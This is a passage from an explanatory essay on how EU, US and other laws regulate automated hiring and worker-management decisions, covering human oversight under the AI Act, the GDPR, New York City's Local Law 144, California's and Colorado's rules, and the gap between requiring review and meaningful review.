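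The Convention defines a platform worker as someone "employed or engaged to work", which seems to exclude a person the platform has rejected. The Council of Europe's 1989 recommendation left a similar gap. The Convention will take effect a year after two states have ratified it, and only for states that have ratified it.

### The AI Act and the ability to oversee

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software for selecting applicants or managing workers as high-risk. High-risk systems are lawful, but the companies that supply and use them have extra duties. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under Article 26, the employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

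Neither article requires anyone to consider each applicant. The software could reject 900 people while a supervisor only watches a dashboard, investigates unusual results and stops the system if it malfunctions. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, but the legislators set no such rule for recruitment.

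The AI Act does not replace the GDPR. An employer with trained supervisors and an excellent dashboard still breaches Article 22 of the GDPR if nobody considers the rejections and no exception applies.

Two parts of Article 14 closely resemble the European Commission's commentary of 1992. The Commission had warned that people may give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result. Article 14 calls this tendency automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. But awareness does not ensure that people resist the bias, since a warning did not stop the biased AI from influencing the Italian and German professionals.

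The other resemblance concerns risk. In 1992 the Commission wanted the share of human judgement to be in proportion to the danger for the individual. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use. This version is fuller and appears in the law itself, while the Commission's appeared only in the commentary. However, the Commission was concerned with how much of a decision a person should make, whereas under the AI Act a more dangerous system may need better controls without a person having to decide more cases.

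These similarities do not prove that the later laws derive from the principle. Psychologists developed the concept of automation bias in research on pilots and other operators, not in commentary on data protection law. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the Act's "human-centric" approach to the European Commission's own AI strategy and its White Paper on AI. The statement in the Act's recitals that AI "should serve as a tool for people" resembles a phrase in the preamble to the 1995 Directive about data-processing systems serving man, which suggests a shared political tradition. Much of the Act's structure, including its duties for suppliers and its risk assessments, comes from product safety law.

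The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and worker management. According to the Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and it was in force by 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. The postponement also covers Article 26(11), which requires employers to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

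### When a reviewer takes the employer outside the law

If a law applies only to decisions that people take no real part in, an employer can avoid it by adding a person. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* makes this point about Article 22 of the GDPR. Several American rules have the same structure, but they come mainly from concerns about discrimination and consumer privacy and not, as far as the documents show, from the French idea.

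New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, applies to hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its score or ranking, gives that result more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor examine it for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants in advance that it will be used.

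An employer could try to escape these duties by giving the software's score 50 per cent of the weight and a manager's rating the other 50. The score would then not outweigh the other criterion. But suppose the manager glances at each application and gives half the applicants a 5 out of 10 and the other half a 6, for reasons unrelated to the score. Converted to the same scale as the score, these ratings are 50 and 60, with a standard deviation of 5. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20, the total has a correlation with the score of

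20 / √(20² + 5²) = 0.97

The software would still determine almost the whole ranking, although the manager officially has an equal say. A regulator should therefore look at how much the ratings vary as well as their official weight.

California's privacy regulator has a better test. Its rules on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and employers already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. To avoid the rules, an employer needs a person who can interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The manager who hands out fives and sixes would fail the second requirement. The test is much like the criteria in the EU authorities' 2018 guidelines. The regulator may have borrowed from them, but anyone trying to stop rubber-stamping might well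 think of the same criteria.

Employers still have an incentive to use real reviewers, because those who do so don't have to give applicants the notice, access to information or, in some cases, the opt-out that the Californian rules provide. Replacing these protections with human review may be reasonable if the reviewers are good, but it is worse for applicants if, as the research on selection suggests, a careful reviewer often chooses less accurately than the software would alone.

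Colorado took a different approach in its AI Act of 2024, which it postponed before the Act could take effect. As originally passed, the Act covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, including a system whose output assisted the decision and could alter its outcome. Having a person review the output would not have exempted an employer. An applicant could have appealed against an adverse decision and, where technically feasible, had a person review it.

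*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives a good reason to cover decision support in this way. Many risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated, because people may simply follow the computer. Under the EU's AI Act, there is also little to gain from adding a reviewer in name only. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, but never those that profile people, as a personality test does.

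### Data protection laws outside the EU

After 2000, the principle spread beyond the EU in several versions. The Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 did not contain it, but the modernised text of 2018 gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having their views taken into consideration". This wording is closest to the reason the European Commission gave in 1990, that people should be able to take part in decisions about them. On a literal reading, someone has to consider the applicant's account of her night shifts, but nobody has to judge her case if she has nothing to add.

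Article 24 of China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on their rights and interests, and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Like the European right to object, these rights take effect only if the applicant invokes them.

Since September 2023, Quebec has required organisations to tell people when a decision is based exclusively on automated processing, and to let them submit observations to a staff member in a position to review the decision. The rule took effect more than two decades after the federal bill that left the principle out.

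Brazil kept the principle's wording but dropped the requirement for human involvement. Its 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to have a natural person review decisions taken solely by automated processing, including decisions that define their professional profile or aspects of their personality. The government deleted the reference to a natural person before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a form of human review in 2019, but the president vetoed it. A rejected applicant in Brazil can therefore ask for a review, but the law does not expressly prevent the employer from using software to carry it out.

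These laws use the European terms "solely" and "automated", and the Brazilian and Chinese laws came after the GDPR. The wording was most likely borrowed, although Brazil made significant changes while keeping most of the text.

### The proposal for ordinary workplaces

A courier in the EU will soon have more protection against dismissal by software than a warehouse worker, though the same kind of program may manage both. The gap matters because such software is common. Wolters Kluwer cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. It found that 90 per cent of American managers and an average of 79 per cent of European managers worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool, but the category includes tools that only schedule shifts.

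EDRi's *Recommended reading* reports that in 2005 a network of experts on fundamental rights recommended a European directive on privacy in employment. Their examples included personality and intelligence tests generated by special software, and recorded interviews that people other than the interviewer could assess.

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces, by 451 votes to 45 with 153 abstentions. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* reports that the members want a human to make every decision on offering or ending employment, renewing contracts, changing pay and disciplining staff. They also want those decisions to be subject to human review, and workers to be able to ask for an explanation of any decision that software makes or supports. The Commission had three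 months to say what it would do or give reasons for refusing.

The request would extend the Platform Work Directive's requirement for dismissals to hiring. The law's effect would depend largely on what counts as a decision on "the offer" of employment. If only the final choice among the 100 interviewees counts, the other 900 applicants would gain nothing, and the law would repeat the French regulator's mistake of 1985. A good law would therefore expressly cover the first sift.

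Governments could also extend the platform rules to other workers when they write them into national law. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the German government did not plan to do so. A Wolters Kluwer article suggests using Convention No. 193 as a benchmark for other workplaces, because workers who cannot understand or challenge a decision need similar help whether or not a platform employs them. It accepts that the safeguards may have to differ, for instance where employees already have a way to appeal.

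### The 1992 examples under later laws

The next table applies the main rules to the European Commission's two examples and to an employer that uses the same personality test but has someone properly consider every application. The entries are interpretations. They assume that the software was trained to score applicants on data about earlier employees and, in the row for the Platform Work Directive, that the employer is a platform.

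| Rules | Software rejects on the test alone | Manager follows a ranking based on the test | Manager considers every application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft, 1992 | not allowed, with exceptions | not allowed, with exceptions | allowed |
| ILO code, 1997 | contrary to the code | contrary to the code | allowed if the applicant may object to the test |
| GDPR, Article 22 | not allowed, with exceptions | not allowed, with exceptions | outside the article |
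| Platform Work Directive | human decision not clearly required; test may be banned | human decision not clearly required; test may be banned | test may be banned |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | allowed with oversight | allowed with oversight | same duties |
| New York City | allowed with audit and notice | allowed with audit and notice | outside the law if the score does not count most |
| California, from January 2027 | allowed with safeguards | allowed with safeguards | outside these rules |
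| Colorado, Act as passed in 2024 | allowed with safeguards | allowed with safeguards | same duties |

Only the European data protection rules and the ILO code treat the Commission's examples as wrong in themselves. Under the American laws and the AI Act, an employer may do what the Commission objected to if it meets certain conditions. The newer laws are often stricter in the last column, where the early rule imposed no further requirements.

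The assumption about how the software learned matters. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, people wrote the scoring rules and set the weights. The AI Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only apply rules defined by people, and New York's rules cover only tools in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs or their weights. The traditional computerised questionnaire that the Commission probably had in mind in 1992 may therefore fall outside both laws. The GDPR still covers it, because that law applies to automated processing of any kind. The older rule is better designed in this respect, since an employer can reject 900 people just as automatically with a simple formula as with AI.

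### What the early rule did not provide for

The early rule applied to the organisation that makes the decision, not the company that supplies the software. The AI Act requires the publisher to build a system that people can oversee, so the publisher is partly responsible for whether oversight is possible. The APA's 1986 guidelines had similar provisions for test developers, but they were only advisory.

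The rule also did not require anyone to compare results across groups. New York's auditors do this by comparing selection rates. If the employer's 1,000 applicants are 500 men and 500 women, and 60 men and 40 women get interviews, the rates are 12 and 8 per cent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.67. Under American federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is generally treated as a sign of possible discrimination. New York's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

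Lawmakers could have anticipated this problem in 1992. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that in the 1980s built a program to sort applications, modelled on its staff's earlier admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had. A medical journal published an account of the case in 1988. Review by the same staff would have offered little protection, since they would probably have agreed with the program. To find the discrimination, someone had to compare the results for different groups.

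However, an audit would probably not help the applicant with 70 points, because night workers are not one of the groups that New York's auditors must compare.

General-purpose models are harder to fit into the Commission's 1992 definition, which required a standard pattern. An employer can now paste a CV into a chatbot and ask whether the applicant would suit the team, without anyone having written down a pattern. The GDPR avoids this problem because it no longer depends on that definition. Under the AI Act, an employer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose such as recruitment can legally become its provider and take on the design duties that a test publisher would otherwise have. Many employers would struggle to perform these duties because they cannot see how the model works.

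The rule also did not account for the number of applications. If the share of human judgement depends on the danger to the individual, an applicant should get the same attention whether she competes with 14 others or 29,999, because she stands to lose the same job. But employers have less time for each applicant as applications increase, and language models that help people write them in minutes are likely to increase them further. In 2018 the EU's authorities accepted that very large numbers of applications may make automation necessary, which means applicants get the least human attention when the most people apply.
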